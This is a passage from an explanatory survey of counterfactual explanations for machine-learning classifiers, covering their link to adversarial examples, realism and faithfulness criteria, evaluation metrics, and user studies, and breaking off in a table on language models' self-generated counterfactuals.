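For an image, the closest flipped point is usually an adversarial example, an image changed so slightly that people barely notice, but enough that the model misclassifies it. Many researchers treated these examples as accidents caused by the huge number of possible images or by chance patterns in the training data. If they are right, such a point reveals a quirk of the model but little about how it normally decides.

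*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that such changes flip a network's prediction because the network relies on patterns that do predict the class. The paper defines a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero when an adversary makes the worst permitted small change to every input.

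Suppose a faint texture and the label each have the value +1 or −1, and the two match in 80% of images. Their product then averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the texture is useful. If an unnoticeable change can reverse the texture in any image, the worst-case average is −1 and the texture is not robust. Training a network only for accuracy does not penalize it for using this texture.

To test whether such features exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which nearly every label looks wrong to a person:

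1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose a target class, such as cat.
2. Alter the image very slightly until an ordinary network classifies it as a cat.
3. Label the altered image "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Train a new network on these images and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

In one version they chose the target class at random. In the other they used a fixed rule, such as turning every dog into a cat, so whatever people could see in the image pointed to the wrong class.

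| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, target class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the strongest evidence, because a network that had learned to recognise dogs by their visible shape would have called real dogs cats. The small alterations must therefore have contained information that also helps classify ordinary images. For the random version, Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge Gabriel Goh's finding that a small part of the accuracy can come from visible features that the alterations changed slightly.

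They conclude that as long as models rely on these features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. This may be too strong. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes a study in which people saw adversarial images and had to choose the label a computer would give. They did so correctly at rates well above chance for most of the images, so people who look for it can see at least some of what the models respond to.

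Not every adversarial example uses a predictive pattern either. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that could teach a network nothing that worked on ordinary images, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that there may be several causes. The question is still open. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units to hold them. A single flipped point that looks like noise therefore shows where the boundary is, but not whether the model changed its answer because of a generally useful pattern or a local accident.

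### When is a counterfactual an adversarial example?

The same optimisation can produce both counterfactuals and adversarial examples, so some researchers consider them the same thing. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, call them formally equivalent and think the difference lies in what the features mean to people. People can make sense of a change in salary on a loan application, but not of a change in 300 pixel values. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular methods for generating the two are equivalent, and derive limits on how much their results can differ.

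Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, objects that counterfactuals and adversarial examples can't be the same in general, because only adversarial examples have to be misclassified. A classifier that is always right has no adversarial examples, but it still has counterfactuals. For an image of a 3, one counterfactual is the closest image that the classifier correctly calls a 9.

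Freiesleben also separates the two by distance. An attacker can use any misclassified input that is close enough, but a counterfactual has to be the closest input with a different output. Suppose a slightly farther approved point makes the same changes as the closest one but also changes the applicant's gender from female to male. The model ignores gender, but an applicant who saw the farther point would think she was refused the loan because she is a woman. By this definition most recorded neighbours are not counterfactuals, although Freiesleben accepts that inputs a little farther away may still be useful explanations.

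The model's boundary is in the same place whether or not an input is misclassified. In another of Freiesleben's examples, an applicant gets a loan by claiming to have two more pets than she does. This is an attack, because her finances are unchanged, but it also shows that the model uses the number of pets. A lender that removed such examples because they looked silly would hide an important fact about its model.

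Freiesleben explains why searches on images mostly find misclassified inputs. Real images are a tiny part of all possible pixel combinations, and those of different classes are far apart. The closest input with a different output is therefore likely to be unlike the training data, and the model's answers on such inputs are unreliable. Tables with a few meaningful columns have simpler relationships between features, and search methods for tables often add constraints that keep the result close to the data. Freiesleben leaves open whether a better distance measure for images would produce fewer adversarial examples.

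### Can a path connect the example to a real case?

One way to avoid artefacts is to require some connection to the training data. In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) call a counterfactual e justified if the model correctly classifies some training case a and gives the same class to every point on some continuous path from a to e. The path need not be straight. They worry that for users such as doctors, an explanation based on no existing medical case could be useless or dangerous.

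They check for unjustified counterfactuals around a case x as follows:

1. Find the nearest training case that the model correctly puts in another class, and draw a ball around x that just reaches it.
2. Sample many points evenly in this ball and keep those that the model puts in that other class.
3. Link any two of these points that are less than a small distance ε apart. All points that a chain of links connects to the training case are justified.
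4. If some groups remain unconnected, sample a wider shell that reaches the next nearest training case of that class, and look for links again. Continue until each group connects to a training case or stops growing. The groups that stop growing are unjustified.

The recorded neighbour passes whenever the model classifies it correctly, because it is a training case connected to itself. Laugel and colleagues used this procedure to measure how often other flipped points fail.

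| Data and model | Cases with unjustified points nearby | Average share of nearby flipped points that are unjustified |
|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers, random forest | 41% | 0.05% |
| Half-moons (artificial), random forest | 37% | 7.0% |
| Boston house prices, random forest | 63% | 16.0% |
| Boston house prices, support vector classifier | 29% | 6.1% |
| Recidivism, random forest | 81% | 26.6% |

The problem looks worse in the first column than in the second. On the Iris data, 41% of cases had an unjustified point nearby, but such points made up only one in 2,000 of the flipped points in the sample. Laugel and colleagues also ran three search methods on the cases where more than a quarter of the nearby flipped points were unjustified. Even in these cases, 94% to 98% of the counterfactuals the methods found on the recidivism data were justified, compared with only 63% to 70% on the Iris data.

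*Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) separates this connection from closeness to the data. It measures closeness by dividing the distance from the counterfactual to the nearest correctly classified case of its class by the distance from that case to its own nearest neighbour in the class. For one flower, this ratio was 0.82 with one search method and 12.98 with another. In a separate test with a support vector classifier that created small regions without any training cases, 17.8% of the counterfactuals were unconnected. Both papers conclude that using the training cases still seems necessary until researchers find something better.

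This is good advice for a doctor who wants an explanation based on real patients, but less suitable for someone who wants to find out what the model does. If a lending model approves an isolated pocket of applicants unlike any past customer, a counterfactual in that pocket is unjustified, but the model does approve those people. An auditor would want to know about that pocket more than about the ordinary approvals around it.

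Two cases can pass the test even if the model gives them the same class for different reasons, although Laugel and colleagues intend the path to link cases that the model treats alike for similar reasons. Suppose a lender's model approves anyone with an income above 2 or savings above 2. A path runs from a customer with a high income and low savings, through customers with plenty of both, to a customer with a low income and high savings. The model approves everyone along the path, but the first customer qualifies because of income and the last because of savings.

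Some models, such as a one-nearest-neighbour classifier, can't fail the test. A straight line from any input to its closest stored case never leaves the class, because that case remains the closest all along the line. But the closest flipped point of such a classifier can look odd. Laugel and colleagues mention ongoing experiments that suggest adversarial examples also pass the test, so a connection to real data does not make an example realistic.

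### How much distance does realism add?

*Very Fast, Approximate Counterfactual Explanations for Decision Forests* (Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada, 2023) presents a compromise between the closest flipped point and the recorded neighbour. The trees in a random forest divide the input space into a vast number of regions, and the forest's output is constant within each. The paper's method, LIRE, searches only the regions that contain at least one recorded case and returns the closest point in them that has the desired class.

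LIRE's result meets the path condition whenever the forest correctly classifies the recorded case in the region, because the straight line between the result and that case stays inside the region. On three datasets, an exhaustive search could also find the closest flipped point. The table gives average straight-line distances over ten cases, with LIRE's distance set to 1.

| Dataset | Closest flipped point | LIRE | Recorded neighbour |
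|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.17 |
| Climate | 0.47 | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| Spambase (junk mail) | 0.09 | 1.00 | 1.09 |

On the junk mail data, the recorded neighbour was on average about 12 times as far away as the closest flipped point. Most of the extra distance came from requiring the point to lie in a region with real data, since LIRE's point was nearly as far away as the neighbour. On a dataset with 2,400 features, however, the recorded neighbour was 11 times as far away as LIRE's point. The sample was small, with ten cases per dataset, and the distances varied widely between cases.

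### Does the example match what the model has learned?

Altmeyer and colleagues accept that realism can come from the wrong source, and propose taking it from the model itself. They call a counterfactual plausible if it could have come from the true distribution of cases in the target class, and faithful if it could have come from the distribution the model has learned for that class.

To see what a network has learned about a class, they start from a random input and repeatedly adjust it to raise the network's score for that class, adding a little random noise at each step. After many steps, the result is approximately a sample from the model's own picture of the class. If x̂₁, …, x̂ₙ are samples obtained this way, the unfaithfulness of a counterfactual x′ is its average distance from them:

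unfaithfulness(x′) = (1/n)·Σ d(x′, x̂ᵢ).

Implausibility is the same average, but with real training cases of the target class instead of the samples. Lower values are better for both measures.

The search method ECCCo looks for an input that the model puts in the target class while keeping three quantities low. The first is the input's distance from the original case, and the second is its "energy", which is the target class's score with the sign reversed. The third is a measure of uncertainty based on how many classes the model can't rule out after calibration on held-out data. ECCCo+ also restricts the search to the main directions in which the data vary.

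The next table gives results for the California housing data. Altmeyer and colleagues tested groups of ordinary networks and groups of joint energy models, which are networks trained both to classify inputs and to generate realistic ones.

| Method | Ordinary: unfaithfulness | Ordinary: implausibility | Joint energy: unfaithfulness | Joint energy: implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' search | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |
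| REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| ECCCo+ | 3.88 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 0.60 |

For the ordinary networks, REVISE halved the implausibility of the counterfactuals but hardly brought them closer to the models' own samples. ECCCo's counterfactuals were closer to those samples than any other method's in the table, but they were also the least realistic. For the joint energy models, whose samples resemble real data, the more realistic counterfactuals were largely also the ones closer to the models' samples. This supports the main claim that a counterfactual should look realistic only when the model has learned a realistic picture of the class.

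ECCCo's advantage was sometimes small. For an ordinary network on handwritten digits, its unfaithfulness was 0.243, against 0.247 for Wachter and colleagues' search, and its implausibility was worse, at 0.420 against 0.344. The comparison also favours ECCCo by design, because ECCCo lowers the same energy that guides the sampling. Measuring unfaithfulness this way requires gradients, so it doesn't work for decision trees. ECCCo's counterfactuals also generally lie farther from the original case than those of the plain search.

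A more basic difficulty is that the formula for unfaithfulness contains the counterfactual and the samples but not the applicant whose decision needs explaining. The same example would therefore have the lowest unfaithfulness for every refused applicant, whether they were refused for low income or low savings. ECCCo takes the applicant into account by penalising distance from them, but that penalty is not part of the faithfulness measure.

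Two models can even make identical decisions while representing a class differently. Suppose two lenders each use a network that computes an approval score and a refusal score and chooses the higher, with ties going to approval. In both networks, the approval score is income + savings − 3 − q and the refusal score is −q. The q cancels when the network compares the scores, so both lenders approve exactly when income and savings add up to at least 3. The two networks also give any particular applicant the same probability of approval.

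In the first network, q is (income − 4)² + (savings − 1)². The network's approval score is highest at an income of 4.5 and savings of 1.5, and samples of the "approve" class gather there. In the second, q is (income − 1)² + (savings − 4)², so the peak is at an income of 1.5 and savings of 4.5. By Altmeyer and colleagues' measure, the most faithful example is a high earner for the first network and a big saver for the second, although both networks give income and savings equal weight in every decision.

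Ordinary training does not control q, because it only rewards the correct comparison between classes. Joint energy models do learn q, since they are also trained to generate realistic inputs. "Faithful" in this sense therefore means true to what the model has learned a class looks like. Jacovi and Goldberg used the word to mean true to the reasoning behind a prediction. An example can be faithful in the first sense without showing which features determined the prediction.

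### Changing the model so that its counterfactuals look realistic

If unrealistic counterfactuals reflect what a model has learned, we can try to train it better. *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) does this by generating counterfactuals while the network is still training. Each round starts from some of the training cases and searches for counterfactuals in a randomly chosen other class. The network is then adjusted so that real cases of that class score higher and the counterfactuals score lower, which makes unrealistic counterfactuals harder to reach.

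The researchers also use the early steps of each search to train the network. As long as no feature has changed by more than a small amount, they treat the altered input as an adversarial example and teach the network to keep giving it the original class. They thus define adversarial examples by the size of the change, whereas Freiesleben requires a misclassification.

The table compares networks trained this way with conventionally trained ones. The second column shows how much the average distance between counterfactuals and real cases fell, and the last two show how often the search reached the target class.

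| Dataset | Reduction in implausibility | Search succeeds, conventional training | Search succeeds, counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentric circles (artificial) | 58.9% | 51% | 100% |
| California housing | 10.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Credit card default | 10.1% | 100% | 72% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10.7% | 100% | 94% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 6.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Adult (census income) | 0.2% (not significant) | 99% | 68% |

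The improvement on real data is modest, about 6% to 11% where it is significant. The paper's headline figure of up to 90% comes from the artificial circles data, on a second measure that compares the whole set of counterfactuals with the whole set of real cases. On that measure, the result for handwritten digits was too noisy to interpret. The search succeeded less often on several datasets. Altmeyer and colleagues expected this because the training removes many of the easy ways to flip a decision.

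The retrained networks also resisted adversarial attacks much better, and their ordinary accuracy hardly changed except on Give Me Some Credit, where it fell substantially. Training only against adversarial examples, without the comparison with real cases, still made counterfactuals more realistic on most of the real tabular data. This is later evidence for the link Freiesleben described between adversarial examples and counterfactuals, since making a model less sensitive to small changes also removes many of its strange counterfactuals.

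These results are evidence of better models, not of better explanations of the old ones. The method can also discourage the network from relying on a feature that people can't change, such as age, by never penalising a counterfactual for giving that feature an unrealistic value. On the credit card data, the network's median sensitivity to age fell from 0.20 to zero, but on Give Me Some Credit it rose from 0.16 to 0.71.

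A lender that retrained its credit card model this way could truthfully tell new applicants that their age played no part in the decision. Someone refused under the earlier model would still need an explanation based on that model, even if its closest flipped point was unrealistic and involved their age.

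## How can the faithfulness of such an explanation be tested?

Whether an explanation passes a faithfulness test depends partly on what the explanation is taken to mean. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe such tests by three choices: which other inputs to compare the case with, which model response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the comparisons into one score. They show that three common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They study explanations that score or select features, but think a similar analysis may apply to counterfactuals.

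DeYoung and colleagues developed two of these tests for text. Both check the features that an explanation selects. The first keeps only those features and checks that the model's score stays high. The second deletes them and checks that the score falls. The lender in the earlier example refuses anyone with a recent missed payment, and also anyone with both a low income and large debts. For an applicant with all three problems, the explanation "missed payment" passes the first test, because a missed payment alone guarantees refusal. It fails the second, because the low income and large debts still lead to refusal. Both results are correct, because the missed payment was sufficient for the refusal but not necessary.

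Running the model once on an opposite-class neighbour is enough to check that the neighbour is valid, meaning that the model assigns it to the opposite class. Claims about where the decision boundary lies or which features mattered need more testing.

### Consistency and sufficiency

*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) proposes two measures that apply to almost any kind of explanation. Let f(x) be the class the model gives to a case x, and e(x) the explanation shown for it. Let x′ be another case, drawn at random from the population in which people will use the explanations.

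- Consistency is the probability that cases with the same explanation get the same class: Pr[ f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x′) = e(x) ].
- Sufficiency is the probability that cases to which the explanation applies get the same class, even if they have a different explanation of their own: Pr[ f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x) applies to x′ ].

Averaging either measure over all cases x gives a score for the whole system. Suppose a program classifies a photograph as savannah and gives the explanation "contains a zebra". Consistency depends on the other photographs that get this explanation, while sufficiency depends on every photograph containing a zebra, including one that the program explains by its baobab tree.

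To estimate consistency from a sample of n cases, Dasgupta and colleagues count, for each case i, the other cases in the sample with the same explanation (Nᵢ) and how many of those also have the same class (Kᵢ). The estimate is

(1/n)·Σ Kᵢ/Nᵢ,

where a case counts as 0 if no other case shares its explanation. The estimate of sufficiency works the same way, except that Nᵢ counts the other cases to which the explanation applies. Suppose a sample contains four refused applicants. Two have customer A as their neighbour, and the other two each have a different customer. The estimate of consistency is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5, even though the sample contains no inconsistency.

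Dasgupta and colleagues trained a linear model to classify film reviews as positive or negative from their words, then compared four ways of highlighting the words that explain a decision.

| Highlighted words | Estimated consistency | Estimated sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| The word with the largest weight in the model | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Words chosen by Anchors, which searches for a rule that nearly fixes the class | 0.54 | 0.61 |
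| The first word | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| All words | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Highlighting every word has a true score of 1 on both measures, because this model gives the same class to any two reviews with the same words. The estimated scores were 0 because no two reviews in the sample had the same explanation.

No estimator can solve this problem in general. Dasgupta and colleagues prove this with a model that splits an infinite set of cases evenly between two classes. One method gives every case its own explanation, so its consistency is 1. Another method sorts the cases into pairs with opposite classes and gives both members of a pair the same explanation, so its consistency is 0.5. A finite random sample has no chance of containing both members of a pair, so the two methods look identical in any such sample.

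When explanations do repeat, the sample has to be large compared with the number of different explanations. The average squared error of the estimate is at most

4/n + ( Σ p(π)·e^(−(n−1)·q(π)) )²,

where the sum runs over all explanations π, p(π) is the share of cases that get explanation π, and q(π) is the share that count as matching it. The second term is small only if most cases have an explanation that the sample is likely to contain more than once. In one experiment, a decision tree with 2,048 leaves explained its own decisions, so the true scores were 1. The estimates took 4,300 cases to reach 0.9.

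Computed counterfactuals rarely repeat, unlike recorded neighbours, which can repeat because they come from a finite list. Dasgupta and colleagues used DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals, to explain the decisions of boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. They estimated consistency for the full counterfactual and for two simplified versions of it. The table gives their results for three two-class datasets.

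| Dataset | Full counterfactual | Only the direction of each change | Only which features changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Bank marketing | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Adult (census income) | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

Simplifying the explanations lets several inputs share the same one, which makes the estimate meaningful, but the estimate then applies to the simplified explanation instead of the original. Unequal classes can also produce a high score. If a model refuses 80% of applicants, an empty explanation that is the same for everyone has a consistency of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

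The scores also depend on the population. When Dasgupta and colleagues split the census data into two groups with different shares of high earners, Anchors had the highest consistency in one group and SHAP, which scores each feature's contribution, had the highest in the other. They advise checking a method on the people it will serve before using it in practice.

### What a neighbour scores by construction

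Some limits of these measures follow from their definitions, although Dasgupta and colleagues do not derive them for neighbours. Suppose a model has two classes and two applicants share the neighbour A. The model must put both applicants in the class that A is not in, so they get the same decision. With two classes, the consistency of a valid opposite-class example is therefore always 1. The zeros in the first column above mean only that the counterfactuals did not repeat.

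Perfect consistency is easy to achieve here, because a lender could also score 1 by showing every refused applicant a randomly chosen approved customer. With three or more classes the score can fall, because the same approved customer might be the neighbour of both an applicant the model refuses and one it refers to a human.

Dasgupta and colleagues show that consistency equals the accuracy of someone who sees only the explanation and guesses the class, choosing each class as often as it occurs among cases with that explanation. It therefore measures whether the explanation contains enough information to recover the decision, not whether it correctly describes how the decision was made. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, find the same gap in systems that describe a language model's internal state in English and then rebuild the state from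 the description. Rebuilding the state successfully shows that the description identifies it, but the description could still be wrong about what the state does.

Sufficiency is more demanding. To measure it, we first have to decide which cases a neighbour "applies to". Dasgupta and colleagues treat a counterfactual as the claim that every input closer to the applicant than the counterfactual is gets the applicant's class. This claim is always true for an exact closest flipped point, so its sufficiency is 1.

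A recorded neighbour can fail. Customer A is 1.90 from the applicant, so the region is a disc of that radius. Suppose that inputs are spread evenly over the disc. If a straight boundary passes at a distance h from the centre of a disc of radius r, the share of the disc beyond it is

( arccos(h/r) − (h/r)·√(1 − (h/r)²) ) / π.

Sufficiency is 1 minus this share. The table shows sufficiency for the three loan models that share the neighbour A and for the earlier model that weights income three times as heavily as savings.

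| Rule | Approves if | Distance to the boundary | Sufficiency of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted rule | 3·income + savings is at least 6 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Sum rule | income + savings is at least 3 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Savings rule | savings exceed 2 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Income rule | income exceeds 1.05 | 0.05 | 0.52 |

Under the income rule, nearly half of the people closer than A would be approved, so A is a very poor guide to where the boundary lies. But none of these scores can be used to tell which feature the model uses. A rule that approved anyone with savings above 1.71 would ignore income, yet its boundary would be at the same distance as the sum rule's and it would also score 0.73.

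The choice of test cases can hide even the large failure. If we measure sufficiency on the same records we chose the neighbour from, it is always 1, because the model gives the applicant's class to every record closer than the neighbour. A fair test needs new cases, or inputs generated to fill the gaps between the records.

### Comparing estimated and actual distances

White and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, measure something closer to the reasons for a decision. They argue that a counterfactual alone doesn't explain enough, because it doesn't show how the features relate to the outcome in general. For instance, two counterfactuals for a rejected loan application would not show that years in a job matter only for people who earn less than $34,000.

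Their method, CLEAR, therefore adds an equation that approximates the model around the case, and tests the equation against the model:

1. For each feature, change only that feature in small steps until the model's class flips. This gives the actual distance to the boundary in that direction.
2. Fit a regression equation to the model's outputs on about 200 artificial cases that lie between the case and points just beyond the boundary.
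3. Use the equation to estimate how far each feature would have to change to flip the class.
4. Take the difference between the estimated and actual changes, ignoring its sign. This is the fidelity error.

In one example, a neural network gave a patient a 0.69 probability of having diabetes. According to the equation, the patient's glucose would have to fall by 0.512 to reach the boundary. The fall actually needed was 0.557, so the fidelity error was 0.045. White and d'Avila Garcez count an estimate as faithful if its error is below 0.25, and report the share of estimates that are faithful. They compare CLEAR with LIME, a popular method that fits a simple linear model around the case.

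| Method | Adult (census income) | Iris flowers | Diabetes | Credit card default | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR, without flipped points in the regression data | 80% | 80% | 57% | 39% | 54% |
| CLEAR, with flipped points in the regression data | 80% | 99.8% | 77% | 55% | 81% |
| LIME | 26% | 30% | 20% | 12% | 14% |

CLEAR would predict new flips less accurately than it does in the second row, because the equation was fitted partly to the points used to test it. The first row is a fairer test, and CLEAR still does much better than LIME there. White and d'Avila Garcez acknowledge that LIME was not designed to estimate these distances, but argue that a satisfactory explanation should be able to do so.

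Their results also show that a general measure of agreement can be misleading. On the credit card data, LIME's equations put over 94% of test cases in the right class but estimated only 12% of the distances well. In one experiment on the census data, CLEAR's own equations fitted the artificial cases almost perfectly and classified 98% correctly, yet only 59% of the distances met the standard.

Changing one feature at a time would distinguish the lender's rules. Under the sum rule, the applicant at (1, 1) could be approved by raising either income or savings by 1. Raising income would not help under the savings rule, nor would raising savings under the income rule. Someone who concluded from A that savings must rise by 1.9 would overestimate the necessary change by 0.9 under the sum rule. Under the income rule, the error could not be measured because no rise in savings would lead to approval.

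This approach fails when a decision depends on a combination of features. For the applicant with a missed payment, a low income and large debts, every single-feature search would find nothing. CLEAR's equation can include terms that combine two features, but the fidelity measure tests only what happens when one feature changes.

### Changing the features that differ

A direct test of the reasons is to change something and see whether the decision changes as the explanation predicts. Šekrst and Geld regard such tests as the standard for research on the internals of language models, because the result doesn't rely on the explanation. In their example, researchers thought a model named the capital of the state containing Dallas by first representing "Texas". When they replaced that internal feature with one for California, the model's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

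We can test a neighbour by copying its differing values into the applicant's case, first one at a time and then in combination. The next table shows what happens if we copy only one of A's values.

| Rule | Only A's income copied | Only A's savings copied | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted rule | refuse | refuse | 0.37 |
| Sum rule | refuse | approve | 0.74 |
| Savings rule | refuse | approve | 1.00 |
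| Income rule | approve | refuse | 0.05 |

Under the income rule, the tiny difference in income was enough for approval and the large difference in savings had no effect, so the test refutes the obvious reading of A, that the applicant was refused because of their savings. Under the weighted rule, the applicant needs both changes, because A's savings without the extra 0.1 of income leave the score just below the threshold.

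The sum rule and the savings rule give the same results, although only the sum rule uses income, because the difference in income between A and the applicant is too small to affect them. A feature that passes this test matters for this pair of cases, but one that fails may still matter if it changes by more than the difference between the applicant and the neighbour, or if it changes together with a feature that has the same value in both.

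The last column uses a condition for faithful counterfactual images from *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026). The change from the original to the counterfactual should point in the direction in which the model's score changes fastest at the boundary. The alignment is the cosine of the angle between these two directions, so 1 means they are the same and 0 means they are at right angles. By this measure, A is an almost perfect guide to the savings rule but nearly useless for the income rule.

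The definition also requires the image to be realistic and nearby points to get the same class. These conditions are hard to check for real images, so the paper substitutes simpler measures. One counts how often a counterfactual also flips the decision of a retrained model. This can filter out flips that depend on accidents of one set of weights. But such an accident may be the correct explanation of how one particular model decides.

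### Training a model on a known rule

We can calculate the alignment for the loan rules because we know them. To do the same for a trained model, a researcher can build training data in which only income determines approval, train a model on it, and confirm that changes in savings don't affect the model's decisions. The researcher then finds the recorded neighbour of each refused applicant and counts how often income is the most prominent difference.

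High earners tend to have more savings, so a neighbour might differ in both features whichever one the model uses. The researcher should therefore train a second model on the same customers, with savings as the rule, and compare the results. If the neighbours suggest the same reasons for both models, those reasons mostly reflect the people in the data.

The same design works for a shortcut if the researcher puts a small mark in the corner of every training photograph of one class and confirms that the classifier relies on it. An edit that removes only the mark and flips the decision would reveal this shortcut. In a recorded neighbour, the mark would be as easy to overlook as the grey edge pixels that identified the computer-generated digits.

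If the neighbour reveals the planted rule, the method can work for that kind of rule and data, but it may not work for an unknown rule in another model. A failure is more informative, because the correct answer is known and the failure can't be attributed to an unknown feature of the model. The likely outcome also depends on how densely the records fill the space. Under the income rule, the applicant is so close to the boundary that most of the difference between the applicant and A is irrelevant to crossing it.

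Researchers appear to have used such tests more often on heat maps and edited images than on recorded neighbours, so there is little direct evidence of how often the nearest opposite-class case would reveal a planted rule.

### Randomising the weights

Another test replaces the trained model with one that has random weights. If the explanations stay the same, they can't depend on what the model learned. Adebayo and colleagues introduced this test for heat maps. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it as a test that could also apply to examples and counterfactuals.

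In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) tested explanations that show similar training examples. For each test case, they ranked all the training examples by relevance, once using the trained network and once using a network with random weights. A measure of relevance passes if the two rankings have little in common. They also checked how often the most relevant example belonged to the predicted class, since people would be unconvinced by a program that called an image a cat because it resembled a dog.

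| Measure of relevance | Randomisation test | Most relevant example has the predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the inputs | failed | 0.62 |
| Distance in the last hidden layer | passed | 0.88 |
| Distance across all hidden layers | failed | 0.85 |
| Influence function | passed | 0.37 |
| Similarity of gradients (by angle) | passed | 1.00 |

The distances here are straight-line distances. The last row compares the directions in which two examples would move the network's weights during training. Distance between the inputs had to fail because it does not use the network. The result for all hidden layers is less obvious, but it may occur because even random layers preserve much of the similarity between inputs.

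Hanawa and colleagues call these minimal requirements, because dependence on the model is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. For example, the influence function passes the randomisation test, but the example it ranked most relevant had the predicted class only 37% of the time. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a checklist for reporting explanations that score features, concludes that methods that barely respond to a model's weights can't by themselves support strong claims about its reasoning.

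The experiment doesn't cover opposite-class neighbours, and they behave differently. Even if we measure distance between the raw inputs, the model's outputs determine which records qualify as neighbours. Suppose a random model assigns each case to one of two classes by a coin toss. If A is the closest record to the applicant, A remains the neighbour with probability 1/2, the chance that the two get different classes. If A is the 40th closest, it remains the neighbour only if the 39 closer records get the applicant's class and A does not, which has probability (1/2)⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion.

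The same customer could therefore seem independent of the model in a small dataset and almost completely dependent on it in a large one. Neither result would show whether the refusal was based on savings. A real network with random weights may also put nearly every case in one class, leaving some applicants with no neighbour. As with removing training examples and retraining, a change in the outcome can only be interpreted against a baseline.

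*Unifying VXAI* also describes a test in which the explanation should not change. The researcher shifts all the inputs by a fixed amount and adjusts the network so that its internal computation and outputs stay the same. A recorded neighbour passes because the shift leaves every distance unchanged. Rescaling one feature instead could make it fail, because that changes the distances.

### Do people predict the model better?

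If an explanation conveys something true about a model, people who have seen it should be better at predicting the model's decisions. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which they tested this with a simulated program that predicted whether someone was over the alcohol limit for driving. The program used the person's weight, gender, drinking time, units of alcohol consumed and whether they had eaten.

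Participants first predicted the outcome for 40 people. After each answer they saw the program's prediction, and one group also saw a counterfactual. They then predicted the outcomes of 40 new cases without explanations or feedback. The group that had seen counterfactuals was more accurate than a group that had seen no explanations.

From the first 40 cases to the second 40, however, accuracy rose only for gender and whether the person had eaten, which each have two possible values. It did not rise for weight, drinking time or units, which vary continuously. People may have learned from the counterfactuals that a full stomach lowers the result, but not where the boundary is, such as how many drinks it takes to cross the limit.

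The counterfactuals in that experiment focused on one feature at a time, which makes them much easier to learn from than most recorded neighbours. Warren and colleagues searched seven datasets for pairs of opposite-class cases that differed in at most two features, at least one of them categorical. Such pairs were fairly common in the data on blood alcohol and contraceptive choice, but they found only one in the other five datasets.

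Other user studies have had mixed results. According to Warren and colleagues, Van der Waa and co-workers found that people who saw examples from a simulated blood sugar app did no better than people who saw no explanation. Lage and co-workers asked people whether a recommendation would change if a feature changed. People found these questions harder, took longer to answer them and made more mistakes. Only about a fifth of the more than 100 counterfactual methods in the literature had undergone any user test, and about 7% had undergone tests of their specific features.

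People's feeling that they understand an explanation doesn't show whether it helped them predict the model. In a study by Kirfel and Liefgreen, people's ratings of how good and comprehensible an explanation was depended on whether it involved features that a person can change. For example, advice to drink less may seem clearer than a remark about body weight, even if both describe the model equally well.

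If people predict the classifier's decisions better after seeing an explanation, that is good evidence that the explanation taught them something useful, but it doesn't show that the explanation described the classifier's internal computation. A lack of improvement is harder to interpret, because an accurate explanation can be too difficult for people to use.

### Language models asked for their own counterfactuals

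One can ask a language model to write a counterfactual instead of searching for one. The model first classifies a text, then edits it as little as possible so that its own answer would change. Running the model again on the edited text, without the earlier conversation, shows whether its answer changes.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, did this with ten open models. The two tasks were judging film reviews as positive or negative and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows how often the edit flipped the model's own answer with the simplest prompt.

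| Model | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 1 billion parameters | 3% | 22% |
| LLaMA, 8 billion | 80% | 65% |
| LLaMA, 70 billion | 82% | 87% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 17% | 53% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 65% | 80% |
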